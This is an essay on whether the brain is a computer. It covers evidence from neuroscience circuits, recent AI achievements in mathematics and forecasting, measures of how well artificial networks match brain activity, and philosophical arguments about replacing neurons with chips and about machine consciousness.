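Jonas and Kording's result weakens one kind of evidence that the brain computes. If a transistor can seem "tuned" to brightness for no interesting reason, then finding a neuron that responds to faces or places does not prove much about what the neuron contributes. The result cannot count against the claim itself, since the chip they studied does compute and their methods missed it. The stronger evidence comes from cases where theorists first worked out how a circuit could do a particular job and experimenters then looked for the parts. Jonas and Kording deliberately started without such a hypothesis, whereas an engineer who suspected that the chip contained an adder could have looked for one.

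The circuit that controls the lobster's stomach is a harder case for defenders of the computational view. Researchers have known most of the connections among its 30 or so neurons for decades. In 2004 Astrid Prinz and colleagues simulated over 20 million versions of a simplified circuit of this kind, with different settings for the cells and connections. About 450,000 produced a realistic rhythm, and their settings varied widely. In real animals, chemicals that wash over the circuit can change its rhythm or switch a neuron from one rhythm to another without changing the wiring.

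A functionalist would expect many different arrangements to do the same job. The effect of the chemicals is a bigger problem, because nobody can predict the circuit's behaviour from its connections, as one can with Shannon's relays. It also isn't clear what the circuit computes. It makes muscles contract in rhythm, as a pacemaker does for the heart, and unlike a compass reading, a rhythm doesn't represent anything, so it can't be inaccurate. Some neural circuits may not be computing at all. In *A Brief History of Wires in the Brain*, Cobb treats the difficulty of understanding the circuit as a reason to build theories from small circuits before attempting the human brain.

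### Models that succeed by leaving things out

The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta thinks that even the successes do not show what the brain really is. She began her career trying to build computational models of cells in the visual system (Cooperrider 2026, *Why the brain is not a computer*). In her book, she argues that the brain is too complicated for any literal description, because no two neurons are the same and they keep changing, and that scientists can make progress only by simplifying (Burnston 2024, *Mazviita Chirimuuta’s The Brain Abstracted*).

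Comparing the brain to a computer is one way to simplify descriptions of it. The comparison lets neuroscientists treat some processes as information processing and the rest as mere support, such as supplying energy. They also simplify the brain itself by studying it under unusually controlled conditions. They can then find patterns that are real and repeatable but partly their own creation. Chirimuuta's historical example is reflex theory, which explained behaviour as a combination of simple reflexes. It worked well for the spinal cord, but its critics argued that it could not explain how a whole animal acts.

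Her argument fits some of the evidence for the prediction error well. Burke's mice had their heads fixed in place and learned about a single tone, which is not how mice normally find food. Seelig and Jayaraman's flies could not leave their ball. The argument is weaker for Gardner's rats, which explored freely and then slept. It also doesn't explain why a theory about adding directions matches the connections in a fly's brain, since those connections grew before anyone experimented on the fly.

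Burnston admires the book but thinks it makes scientific frameworks look more fixed than they are. Modern reinforcement learning, the field that produced the dopamine formula, still uses ideas from the old theories of conditioning. Chirimuuta also assumes that computation must proceed in algorithmic stages and ignores analog computation, although many neuroscientists now describe smoothly changing activity as computing. Burnston asks how Chirimuuta can say without qualification that the brain could not be a computer if every description of the brain is only one simplification among others.

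### Whether to say "compute"

The neuroscientists Luiz Pessoa and Xaq Pitkow and the philosopher Luis Favela discussed the same problem on a podcast in December 2026. The Transmitter's *Brains aren’t computational machines, so what are they?* (2026) presents it as a debate about whether researchers should use the word "computation" for brain activity at all.

Pitkow looks for principles behind what brains do. The interview *Xaq Pitkow shares his principles for studying cognition in our imperfect brains* (Middlebrooks, 2025) quotes him as saying that "the only things that are understandable are the principles". He accepts that evolution produces messy, limited brains, and asks what algorithm would be best for an animal with those limits. A typical problem is how an animal should combine uncertain evidence with what it already believes. The fly's compass suits this approach because the mathematics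 of adding directions explains why its connections have to be where they are.

Favela is more sceptical. He joined Kelty-Stephen, Cisek and colleagues (2022) in arguing that scientists had stretched the computer metaphor far enough to see its limits, and they looked for a replacement. In a survey published in 2023, he and Edouard Machery found that researchers were unsure which kinds of brain activity count as representations and preferred to describe brain activity in terms of causes. These findings are a problem for definitions like Maley's, which say that computation requires representations. They matter less for the fly, because experimenters can move the bump and watch the fly turn.

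Pessoa mainly disputes the idea that each part of the brain has its own function. In *The Entangled Brain* (2022), he argues that emotion, perception and decision-making depend on large, overlapping networks, and that the same region takes part in many of them. The Transmitter's *Beyond Newtonian causation in neuroscience* similarly argues that when researchers make a rodent freeze by stimulating neurons in its amygdala, they identify a cause of freezing but do not explain how the brain as a whole produces behaviour over time.

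Pessoa's argument does not refute the computational view, because a brain without separate parts for separate jobs could still compute. But it does suggest that the theories' successes may come from favourable cases. A fly's compass has one main job, and theorists can say what the correct answer would be. For fear or a change of mind, they would first have to say what the brain is supposed to compute.

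## What artificial intelligence adds to the evidence

Neuroscientists could test theories of the fly's compass because they could find the circuit and record from it. Nobody can yet do this for human abilities such as proving a theorem or forecasting an election. Defenders of the computational view often point instead to machines that can do these tasks.

The older machines did some of what people used them to explain. Garden statues moved and telegraphs delivered messages, but neither reasoned. Computers now do much of what people do by thinking, more than any of the older machines did.

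### A theorem and a forecasting contest

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is a claim about where a certain function equals zero, which determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

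The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof is correct. Two independent tools confirmed that it proves the right statement, and several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted every step. Dozens of people compiled the proof on their own computers and got the same file. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that the proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms.

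Checking a proof in this way is close to what Hobbes meant by reckoning, except that Lean has an exact rule for every step. Finding a proof is much harder. In principle, a computer could check every possible string of symbols, shortest first, until it found a proof, but for a long proof this would take far longer than the age of the universe. Alpöge and Claude needed a much more efficient way to search.

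Alpöge did some of the thinking. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him saying that he guided the approach until Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. Other results needed less guidance. In October, OpenAI published hundreds of mathematical results at once, and its model had received most of the problems in a single prompt.

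Forecasting requires a different ability, because nobody can derive future events from axioms. AFP reported that AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup in September 2026, the first time an AI had won the contest, which is open to people and machines. Entrants estimate the probability of events such as an American attack on Iran. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* warns that luck matters a great deal in a contest of about fifty questions.

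*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a separate comparison between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which could easily be chance. A year earlier they had led by 20. Four of the professionals still beat every individual bot, so the best AI systems seem to be about as good as the best people, not clearly better. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) says researchers still need to test AI systems on less traditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash.

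### Three conclusions

People may draw any of three conclusions from such achievements.

1. Computation is enough for these tasks.
2. Brains do these tasks by computation.
3. Brains use the same computations as the AI systems.

These achievements show only that computation is enough to produce them. Claude and the forecasting bots run on digital computers, so they do everything by computation. This is true even if, as Searle would say, they understand nothing. A critic could object that they are borrowing human thought, because they learned from text that people wrote. But human mathematicians learn from other people too, and nobody had published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis for Claude to copy.

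Getting from machines to brains takes a further argument. Harnad (2019) observes in *Codes, communication and cognition* that we can build an artificial heart, connect it up and see whether it works, and that this is part of the proof that we know how a heart pumps blood. It is only part of the proof because a machine can do the same job differently, as a pocket calculator does with arithmetic. Many of the heart pumps that surgeons implant today push blood with a spinning rotor, and some patients with these pumps have no pulse.

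The Riemann hypothesis may be an example from mathematics. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that Alessandro Maria Masullo had already drafted a 900-page proof without AI, which other mathematicians are still checking. If it is correct, the theorem has two very different proofs, and we can't tell from the theorem alone how anyone found either of them.

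The achievements are still some evidence that brains compute. If computers had kept failing at such tasks for another century, people would reasonably have suspected that brains do something else. Suppose someone thinks the computational view of mind is as likely to be true as false, and that computers were almost certain to succeed if it is true but had a 50 percent chance if it is false. The success should raise their confidence in the view from 50 to about 67 percent. Someone who expected computers to succeed in either case should not change their mind.

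To show that brains do these tasks by computation, researchers would have to find the steps in the brain, as they have begun to do for the fly's sense of direction. A person who checks a proof line by line is following an algorithm, as Turing's clerk did, but mathematicians seldom work this way. People cannot learn much from 17 million lines of Lean, so Rubinstein has been writing a guide to the new proof and has already reached 265 pages.

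Researchers must compare brains and AI systems directly to find out whether they use the same computations. Since about 2014, many have done this by recording brain activity and checking how well it matches the activity inside an artificial neural network.

### How researchers score a match

An artificial neural network consists of layers of simple units, and training adjusts the weights of the connections between them until the network does its task well. Given a picture, each layer produces a list of numbers, which researchers can compare with a brain scan of a person who sees the same picture.

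In *Only Brains Align with Brains*, Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026) compared 47 networks with brain scans of ten people watching three-second video clips. The scanner measured changes in blood oxygen, which rises where neurons are active. The researchers fitted the comparison on 1,000 clips, tested it on another 102, and scored the match in two ways.

The more common score is linear predictivity. The researchers reduce a layer's response to each clip to 5,919 numbers, *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on, and predict the response of one small patch of the brain as a weighted sum:

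predicted response = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*₅₉₁₉*a*₅₉₁₉

A computer chooses the weights that best fit the 1,000 clips, with a penalty for large weights. The researchers then use the same weights to predict the responses to the 102 new clips. A score of 1 means the predictions are perfect, and 0 means they are no better than guessing the average every time. With so many adjustable weights, a network can score well if the useful information is somewhere in the layer, even if the brain handles that information differently.

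The other score, representational similarity, doesn't need this fitting. For every pair of clips, the researchers calculate how much the network's responses to the two clips differ, then do the same for the brain's responses. Here is an invented example with three clips.

| Pair of clips | Difference in the network | Difference in the brain |
|---|---|---|
| Dog and wolf | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Dog and train | 0.9 | 1.0 |
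| Wolf and train | 0.8 | 0.9 |

The score is the correlation between the two columns, which here is almost 1. The differences are larger in the brain, but in both the network and the brain, the responses to dogs and wolves are similar and the response to trains is different. With 102 clips there are 5,151 pairs.

### Unlike networks with equal scores

Höfling and colleagues found that very different networks scored about equally well. The best included V-JEPA 2, which learns to predict hidden parts of videos, CLIP, which learns to match pictures with captions, and VGGT, which works out the three-dimensional shape of a scene. In most brain regions, several networks effectively tied for first place. If three networks with different training and designs match the brain equally well, the score can't show which of them computes as the brain does.

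By the linear score, the best networks also predicted a person's brain activity at least as well as another person's brain did. Scans of a single person are noisy, which makes one brain a poor predictor of another, so this result doesn't show complete success.

Höfling and colleagues therefore added a stricter test. They used the activity of one region in one person's brain to predict every visual region in another's, which gave each region its own pattern of high and low scores. For example, the first visual area of the cortex, V1, should predict V1 in other people well and more advanced areas less well. These patterns were very similar from person to person. None of the 47 networks reproduced them as well as another brain did, and the V-JEPA networks, which scored best on the ordinary test, did badly in most regions. Höfling and colleagues conclude that a network can predict brain activity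 well without being a good model of how the brain works.

In the 2010s, neural networks that were better at recognising objects also tended to match the brain better, and many researchers took this as a sign that brains and networks had found the same solution. That trend has since broken down, as Linsley, Feng and Serre argue in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (2025). The AI systems of 2026 are therefore not necessarily more like brains than their weaker predecessors.

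### How much of the match comes from learning?

If a network matches the brain because it has learned to see, an untrained network with random weights should match it much less well. *Sparse components distinguish visual pathways & their alignment to neural networks* (2025) tests this with AlexNet, a network that recognises objects. In the ventral stream, the brain's main pathway for recognising objects, the trained network's predictions had a correlation of 0.180 with the recordings. The untrained network's predictions had a correlation of 0.091, so about half the trained network's score required no training.

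On a stricter measure, the trained network scored 0.187 in the ventral stream but only 0.058 and 0.047 in two other visual pathways, close to the level of an untrained network. This is some of the better evidence that brains and networks share a solution, because a network trained to recognise objects matched the pathway that recognises them much more closely than the other two.

The evidence is weaker for V1. In *Supervised Training Rapidly Degrades Early Visual Cortex Alignment* (2026), networks learned to classify small pictures. With the standard training method, their match with V1 fell by 90 percent after one pass through the pictures, while their match with a region that responds to objects rose somewhat. *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026) instead finds that ordinary training improves the match with V1, but only modestly. Hand-designed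 filters that detect edges at particular angles and scales predicted V1 substantially better than any of the trained networks in the study.

The hand-designed filters are an explicit calculation, so their success fits the idea that V1 computes something. But their success is also evidence against V1 computing what AI systems have learned to compute.

### Language models and their controls

Researchers score language models in the same way, using brain recordings of people listening to stories or reading sentences. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (2025) reports that the match between model and brain is specific to models trained on human language, so it does not come simply from the network's design. However, the scores depended heavily on information about each word's position, which is much simpler for a model and a brain to share than the meaning of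 a sentence.

*Alignment between Brains and AI* (2025) argues that brains and artificial neural networks have converged, the way unrelated species sometimes evolve similar organs. As evidence, it reports that the deeper layers of vision models match the brain's visual areas much better than the shallow layers, and that language models match a wider range of brain regions.

*Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) tests whether slow drift could explain such scores. Brain activity drifts slowly, so anything else that drifts slowly may seem to predict it. One control shifts a language model's activity in time so that it no longer lines up with the words the person heard. If the shifted activity predicts brain activity just as well, the words cannot be the reason for the match.

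Jia reanalysed three sets of recordings. The language model beat a simple baseline in 196 of 414 comparisons, but it never beat both the baseline and the best control. When Jia combined this test with three stricter ones, none of 146 cases passed.

This does not refute the earlier studies, and Jia does not present it as a general verdict. Even before the controls, only 35 of the 414 comparisons gave a positive score, so the models were poor predictors in this analysis. Of the 414 comparisons, 378 came from a single set of recordings. Jia also ran one of the stricter tests with brain recordings in place of the model. They passed in one set, but in another, even a second person's brain recordings failed. A language model's failure in that set therefore does not show that it is less like a person's brain than another person's brain is.

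### What AI took from neuroscience

Engineers copied some of the similarities between artificial networks and brains, so not all of them are discoveries. Artificial units descend from McCulloch and Pitts's model neurons. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima based a network on David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's studies of the visual cortex in cats. Its early units respond to small parts of an image and later ones combine their results, an arrangement that AlexNet inherited. That may be why even an untrained AlexNet resembles the visual cortex to some extent. Mumford (2020), in *The Convergence of AI code and Cortical Functioning*, calls artificial networks "loosely based" on neurons and thinks that work on language has since brought them closer to biology in several ways.

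Researchers at DeepMind pointed out in a debate about neural coding that engineers did not copy everything. Neuroscientists often say that a neuron "encodes" a stimulus when its firing varies with the stimulus, and that other parts of the brain "decode" the signal. Romain Brette criticised this way of speaking in 2019 because the experimenter knows what the stimulus was, but the brain has only its own activity. In *Neural coding* (2019), his response to commentators, he notes that heart cells fire faster when a person runs faster, but nobody thinks the heart encodes running speed. He accepts, however, that it can make sense to speak of codes in the sense organs, where light or sound becomes a nerve signal.

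Santoro, Hill and colleagues (2019), in *Is coding a relevant metaphor for building AI?*, largely took Brette's side. Their main example was AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. Its designers specified its goal, how it interacts with its environment, how it plans and how it learns. Santoro and colleagues write that none of these "fundamentally depend on considerations from neural coding". Their claim is limited to neural coding, and AlphaGo did draw on neuroscience in other ways. It used artificial neural networks, and it learned partly from reward, an idea with roots in research on animals.

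Santoro and colleagues also argue that an agent's own decisions determine what it will see next, so there is no fixed list of stimuli for it to encode. Brette cites this argument with approval, but Santoro and colleagues go on to say that neuroscience needs "high-level computational and algorithmic theories", the kind Brette doubts. One of them, Timothy Lillicrap, later joined Blake Richards in arguing that the brain is literally a computer. So even if the success of AlphaGo counts against neural coding as a guide to building intelligent machines, it leaves the computational view standing.

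Brette's example of the heart also applies to scores that measure how well networks match brains. A network's activity may predict a brain region's activity even if no other part of the brain uses the information they share. To find out whether the brain uses it, experimenters would have to change the region's activity, as they did with the fly's compass.

### How independent is the agreement?

Agreement between networks and brains is weaker evidence if engineers copied the networks' design from the brain, but copying cannot explain all of the agreement. V-JEPA 2 and one version of CLIP matched the brain as well as any network did, and both are transformers, a design that engineers first developed for translating text and did not model on the visual cortex.

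But transformers and brains also learn from similar material. Natural scenes contain strong regularities, and Höfling and colleagues suggest that any good visual system will adapt to them. Brains and networks could therefore represent these regularities similarly and still recognise a dog in different ways. Language models are even less independent of brains, because they learn from text that people wrote.

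AI researchers have also offered explanations to neuroscience, as they did with the dopamine formula. In 2018 two groups trained networks to keep track of their position, and some units developed patterns like those of grid cells. Santoro and colleagues took this as a sign that grid cells can arise when a system learns to navigate well. But in 2022 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues trained thousands of networks on the same kind of task, and most learned it without developing grid-like units. Those units appeared only when the researchers made particular choices about what the network should output. The networks' resemblance to the brain therefore depended partly on choices by people who already knew about grid cells.

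## Replacing neurons with other materials

Researchers could learn more about whether the brain's material matters by replacing a neuron with a device and seeing what changes than by comparing artificial networks with intact brains. Philosophers have imagined doing this to a whole brain since at least 1980, and engineers have begun to do it on a small scale.

Substrate independence is the claim that the same mental process could run in a different material. The computational view of mind implies this for thinking, since different materials can carry out the same algorithm. Some people also claim it for consciousness. For example, *Testing the Machine Consciousness Hypothesis* (Fitz, 2025) starts from the hypothesis that consciousness is a "substrate-free functional property" of certain computational systems.

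### Pain in an octopus

In 1967 Hilary Putnam argued against the theory that mental states such as pain are states of the brain. If it were true, every creature in pain would have to be in the same physical and chemical state. Putnam was sure that octopuses feel pain, as mammals do, but their nervous systems are very different. He allowed that evolution might have produced the same state twice, as it produced similar eyes in octopuses and mammals. But the theory would be false if even one mental state, such as hunger, depended on different physical states in the two animals. He thought it "overwhelmingly probable" that at least one did.

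Putnam concluded that all creatures in pain have in common a state that plays the same role. Injury causes it, and it makes the animal pull away and avoid the danger in future. Multiple realizability is the idea that different physical states can play the role of one mental state. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*, this idea was a premise in the most influential argument against identifying mental states with brain states.

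William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale replied in 1999 that Putnam's argument relies on describing pain loosely but brains in detail. An octopus's pain, examined closely, probably differs from a person's as much as its brain does, and if both are described loosely, the pains and the brains are alike. Octopuses also have neurons, so even if Putnam was right about them, his example does not show that anything could think or feel without neurons.

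### One neuron at a time

In a 1980 reply to Searle, the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn went further. He imagined gradually replacing your neurons with chips that had the same inputs and outputs. You would probably go on talking as before, but if Searle was right, you would at some point stop meaning anything by your words, which Pylyshyn thought was absurd.

*What Is a Mind?* applies the idea repeatedly. If replacing one chunk of the brain leaves experience the same, replacing the next chunk must do so too, and so on until no brain is left. But a similar argument would prove that one grain of sand is a heap, since taking a single grain from a heap always seems to leave a heap.

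In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) avoids this problem by asking what the person would experience halfway through the replacement. His argument has four premises.

1. A chip could affect its neighbours exactly as a neuron does, so chips could replace all of a person's neurons one by one without changing how the parts interact.
2. If the robot at the end had no experience, then experience must have either vanished suddenly or faded gradually along the way.
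3. It would not vanish suddenly, because then replacing one neuron, or even a few molecules, could switch off everything a person sees and hears.
4. It would not fade, because then a rational person would be wrong about almost everything they were experiencing.

If all four are true, the robot has experiences like the original person's. Chalmers supports the last premise by imagining a man with a headache at a basketball game, looking at bright red and yellow uniforms. Joe is Chalmers's name for the man halfway through the replacement. If experience fades, Joe might see pale pink and murky brown and feel only a twinge. But the parts of his brain still interact as before, so he tells his friends how bright the uniforms are, and believes it. He isn't drunk, distracted or ill. Chalmers accepts that such a person could exist without contradiction, but considers it very unlikely that anyone in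 Joe's condition could be so wrong about his own experience.

Searle had imagined a different outcome, in which a patient goes blind during the replacement and wants to cry out, but hears their own voice calmly say that they see a red object. Chalmers answers that nothing in the patient's head could correspond to this horror, since the remaining neurons are doing what they would have done anyway and Searle would hardly attribute the horror to the chips.

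The philosopher Ned Block rejects premise 4. *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (Mogensen, 2025) reports Block's objection that something is wrong with Joe, because Joe can no longer tell what he is experiencing. Chalmers calls Joe healthy because Joe's parts interact normally, but that assumes what Chalmers set out to prove, that only the interactions matter. Block's objection seems right, though he must then accept that people like Joe are possible.

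Mogensen himself rejects premise 2. Suppose that an experience is a pattern of activity across the whole brain, and that only activity in brain tissue counts, just as only H₂O counts as water. As chips replace neurons, the pattern stays the same but becomes less and less clearly a pattern of brain activity. Halfway through, there may be no definite answer to whether Joe sees bright red. He definitely does not see pale pink, since that would be a different pattern. So his experience neither fades to pink nor vanishes when one particular neuron is replaced. People who already believe that consciousness requires brain tissue can use this reply to resist the argument, but it gives nobody else a reason to share that belief.

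Chalmers also describes a switch between a part of the brain and a chip that does the same job. If the material affected experience, flipping the switch could make an apple look red, then blue, then red again, without the person ever noticing. He once thought this was his stronger argument, but according to Mogensen he now prefers the one about Joe.

Most of this dispute does not affect the claim that thinking is computation. Whatever colours Joe sees, he remembers the same names, recognises the same faces and chooses the same chess moves. The claim about thinking depends almost entirely on premise 1, that a chip could do a neuron's job.

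Even if premise 1 is true, it does not prove that neurons compute. A plastic valve can replace a metal one, although neither computes anything. Chalmers notes that if neurons did something no algorithm could do, chips might be unable to copy them, but his principle would still hold for any device that could copy them. Substrate independence could therefore be true even if the computational view, which requires it, is false.

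### Byrnes's radio link

Steven Byrnes's version keeps the 0.2 percent of neurons that sense and act and links them by radio to a computer, so it doesn't require chips small enough to fit between neurons. The radio would cause little delay, because a radio signal travels 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, while a nerve impulse moving at 60 metres per second travels 6 centimetres. Byrnes thinks the person would do as well as before, but that nobody could replace a spleen this way.

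A reader of Byrnes's post objected that doctors already use artificial hearts, dialysis machines and insulin pumps, whereas nobody can replace a brain. These devices show that being replaceable by other materials does not set brains apart from other organs. A dialysis machine cleans blood with a plastic membrane instead of living tissue. But it has to be connected to the patient's bloodstream, because a kidney supplies clean blood, which a radio signal cannot carry. Byrnes contrasts organs that supply a substance or a physical force with the brain, which supplies signals.

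The pancreas both makes insulin and controls how much is released. Many people with diabetes wear a sensor that reports their blood sugar by radio every few minutes, a small computer that calculates a dose, and a pump that delivers insulin. The computer can take over control of the dose, but the insulin must still be supplied. Byrnes accepts that the brain is a gland too. It produces substances including a hormone that makes the kidneys save water, so Byrnes's patient would also need some substances supplied.

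His test is still too easy to pass to be good evidence for an algorithm. The heart's natural pacemaker passes it, since electronic pacemakers replace its signals every day, but few people would say that it thinks. A computer could also replace a clock's pendulum by simulating the swing and sending a pulse for each tick, though a pendulum is just a weight on a rod. Another reader pointed out that Byrnes's patient would do equally well if the brain had used a quantum process that an ordinary computer could imitate only with 100,000 times as much work. If the patient did well, that would show that a computer can produce the signals the missing part of the brain had contributed, but not how the brain had produced them.

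### What engineers have replaced so far

The most successful device of this kind is the cochlear implant. It takes over from the inner ear's hair cells, which turn sound into nerve signals. A processor behind the ear splits sound into frequency bands and sends instructions by radio through the skin to between 12 and 22 electrodes. Each electrode stimulates a different part of the auditory nerve, producing a different pitch, much as Helmholtz's theory of hearing predicts. By 2022 surgeons had fitted more than a million implants. Many users can talk on the telephone, but music often sounds poor, which is not surprising when about 20 electrodes replace about 3,500 inner hair cells. However, the implant only supplies the brain with signals, and the hair cells it replaces belong to the part of the nervous system that Byrnes would keep.

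Memory devices come closer to replacing part of the brain's work. In 2011 Theodore Berger and colleagues trained rats to remember which of two levers they had pressed a few seconds earlier. They recorded from two neighbouring regions of the hippocampus, a part of the brain that forms memories, and fitted equations that predicted the second region's activity from the first's. They then gave the rats a drug that disrupted the hippocampus and made them worse at the task. When a device stimulated the second region with the pattern the equations predicted, their performance largely recovered.

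In 2018 Robert Hampson, Berger and colleagues tried a similar method on a small group of epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains. The patients' short-term memory for pictures improved by about 37 percent. These equations work with the firing of a few dozen neurons at most, and the device assisted existing tissue rather than replacing it. But the result suggests that a calculation can produce signals the rest of the brain can use.

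In 2000 Attila Szűcs and colleagues built an electronic copy of a neuron from the circuit that controls the lobster's stomach. They connected it to living neurons that had lost their normal rhythm after being isolated from the rest of the circuit, and the mixed group regained that rhythm. In 2019 Alain Nogaret's group in Bath made chips that copied individual rat neurons, including one type from the hippocampus. The chips' voltages matched the real cells' with 94 to 97 percent accuracy over 60 different patterns of electrical input.

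A cortical neuron with thousands of inputs is harder to copy. In 2021 David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London trained artificial networks to imitate a large neuron from a rat's cortex. They needed a network five to eight layers deep to predict its firing to within a millisecond. One good version had seven layers of 128 units, or 896 units for a neuron that McCulloch and Pitts would have represented with one. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed one kind of receptor from the neuron, a single layer was enough, so most of the complexity came from that receptor and its effects in the neuron's branches.

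If all of the human cortex's roughly 16 billion neurons were this complicated, a copy would need about 14 trillion units. That number is large but finite, and the units are simple. A more serious limitation is that the network imitated a detailed computer model of the neuron, so it could not reproduce anything the model left out.

### What the chips would leave out

Models of neurons leave out a lot. In *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, Cao (2022) argues that neurons do much more for their neighbours than send electrical impulses, and that few materials could do all of it. For example, neurons release nitric oxide, a gas that spreads through the surrounding tissue instead of crossing a single synapse. Glia, the brain's other main type of cell, regulate synapses, and in fruit flies some directly control how the animal reacts when startled.

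Cao also argues that evolution has entangled the brain's signals with its metabolism. Cells store energy in a molecule called ATP, but they also release ATP as a signal. One of its breakdown products, adenosine, makes people sleepy, and coffee keeps them awake mainly by blocking adenosine's effects. A chip that runs on electricity would not produce adenosine unless someone designed it to.

Cao is still a functionalist. She agrees that a mental state is defined by what it does, but thinks that perhaps only something very like living neurons can do it. She points out that a brain's colour has no function, yet it may be impossible to make a working brain from green materials. If she is right, Chalmers's principle could be true but not apply to silicon.

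The natural reply is that a chip doesn't need to release gas if its neighbours are chips too. It can send them a number that stands for how much gas would have reached them. In Chalmers's series, the chips need to handle chemicals only where they meet living tissue, and he would replace glia as well if they matter. Cao answers that this may take far too much computing. Simulating a single interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond already takes an enormous amount. But a copy may not need to follow every molecule. The Bath chips, for example, reproduced a neuron's voltage without simulating its proteins. Neither side knows how much detail can be left out. Cao herself is "agnostic, or even optimistic" about narrow abilities tested under restricted conditions.

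Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, credits Cao with starting his doubts, and argues against the idea that a chip could be an exact functional copy of a neuron. If a chip responds a millisecond late, it is not doing quite the same thing as the neuron. These small differences will add up as more neurons are replaced, so the parts will stop interacting as they did before, and experience might change or fade too.

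Chalmers has replied that neurons are noisy, so a chip is an adequate replacement if its response falls within the range the neuron might have produced. Godfrey-Smith objects that neurons also change through use and never respond to the same stimulus in the same way twice, so a small difference now can lead to a larger one later.

Godfrey-Smith is right that an exact copy is unlikely. But people's brains also change from hour to hour, such as when they are tired or have just had coffee, and people can still add up a bill. An approximate copy might be enough for thinking. Godfrey-Smith says his argument leaves open whether a computer could reproduce everything important.

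In *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism*, he bases his positive case about experience on cognitive processes that are part of an organism's metabolism. In the 2023 talk, he emphasises the slow electrical rhythms that spread across large parts of a brain. One of his examples is an experiment in which Martyna Grabowska and colleagues showed flies a large and a small object that flickered at different rates. The flies usually attended to the larger one, and its flicker showed up in their brain activity. When the researchers activated a reward circuit in the flies' brains to make the smaller object more attractive, the flies paid more attention to it, and a brain rhythm of 20 to 30 cycles per second synchronised with its flicker.

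Godfrey-Smith infers that such rhythms may help to produce experience, and that AI systems would need new hardware with something physically similar. The experiment links the rhythm to attention, which is a function, but does not show that the flies felt anything. He also says he can't yet answer Block's question of why the flicker of electric lights has no obvious effect on people's experience.

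### Twenty watts

In *Energy Requirements Undermine Substrate Independence and Mind-Body Functionalism*, Thagard (2022) argues that substrate independence is false. He reasons that all real information processing needs energy, and that how a system gets and uses energy depends on its material, so information processing depends on the material too.

A human brain runs on about 20 watts. Thagard cites an estimate that an artificial neural network of the same size would need half a gigawatt on today's computers, which is 25 million times as much and about the output of a nuclear power plant. No animal could find enough food for that. He also argues that chips could not replace neurons gradually because they are too big, operate on different timing and need a different power supply. Artificial hearts have had similar trouble: surgeons implanted the first Jarvik heart in 1982, and 40 years later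 such hearts were still only temporary replacements.

These are good reasons to expect that nobody will carry out Chalmers's replacement soon. But they don't refute substrate independence, because needing some material is not the same as needing a particular one. Every pump needs energy, and some materials make better pumps than others, but a pump doesn't have to be made of muscle. Thagard grants that his argument is not strictly deductive and shows only that substrate independence fails in important real cases.

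The energy gap also depends heavily on design. Thagard mentions an IBM chip that runs a million simple artificial neurons on 70 milliwatts. At that rate, 86 billion of them would use about 6,000 watts, which is 300 times what the brain uses but less than a ten-thousandth of half a gigawatt. The comparison favors the chip because its neurons are much simpler than real ones and the estimate excludes the energy needed to connect so many chips.

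### A simulated storm

Searle pointed out in 1980 that nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to leave people drenched, and asked why anyone would expect a computer simulation of understanding to understand anything. The comparison has since become a standard argument against conscious machines.

The usual reply is that a simulated calculator really adds. A comment on *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness* gives another example, a simulated Atari console on which people can really play the game Adventure. If a process is a computation, a simulation that carries out the same steps is that process.

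This reply works only if thinking resembles the calculator more than the storm, and Byrnes's radio link offers a way to check. A storm affects a town through water and wind, which no signal can replace. If someone connected a simulated storm to a sprinkler system, people would get wet, but the water would come from the sprinklers. If someone connects a chess program to a robot arm, the arm moves the pieces, but the program determines which move to make. Most of what other people get from someone's thinking is, like the choice of move, something a signal can carry, such as an answer, a plan or a proof. So thinking resembles the calculator more than the storm, at least in its results.

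Feeling has no such product to check. A sum is correct no matter who or what worked it out, but a machine that says it is in pain might not be in pain. One of Byrnes's readers asked whether the person with the radio-linked brain could enjoy a nice cup of tea. Byrnes's claim covers everything that person does, so they would drink the tea and praise it, but nobody else could tell from this whether they enjoyed it.

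The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025) that computation is not sufficient for consciousness, and that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. His essay *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* makes the case for general readers. Alex O'Connor's *Why AI Will Never Be Conscious* summarises one of the essay's points, that some neurons interact with metabolism, so a complete simulation of a brain would have to include metabolism. Seth does not rule out that an artificial system could be conscious if it were in some sense alive.

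A simulation could, in principle, include metabolism. Seth's view therefore also needs the claim that simulating metabolism does not make a computer alive, just as simulating a storm does not make it wet. This is plausible, but it does not explain why consciousness should need real metabolism. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, replies that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living things. Others dispute the contrast between life and computation. *Only What Is Alive Can Be Conscious* contrasts Seth's essay with an earlier one by Blaise Agüera y Arcas and James Manyika of Google, who write that "life is inherently computational".

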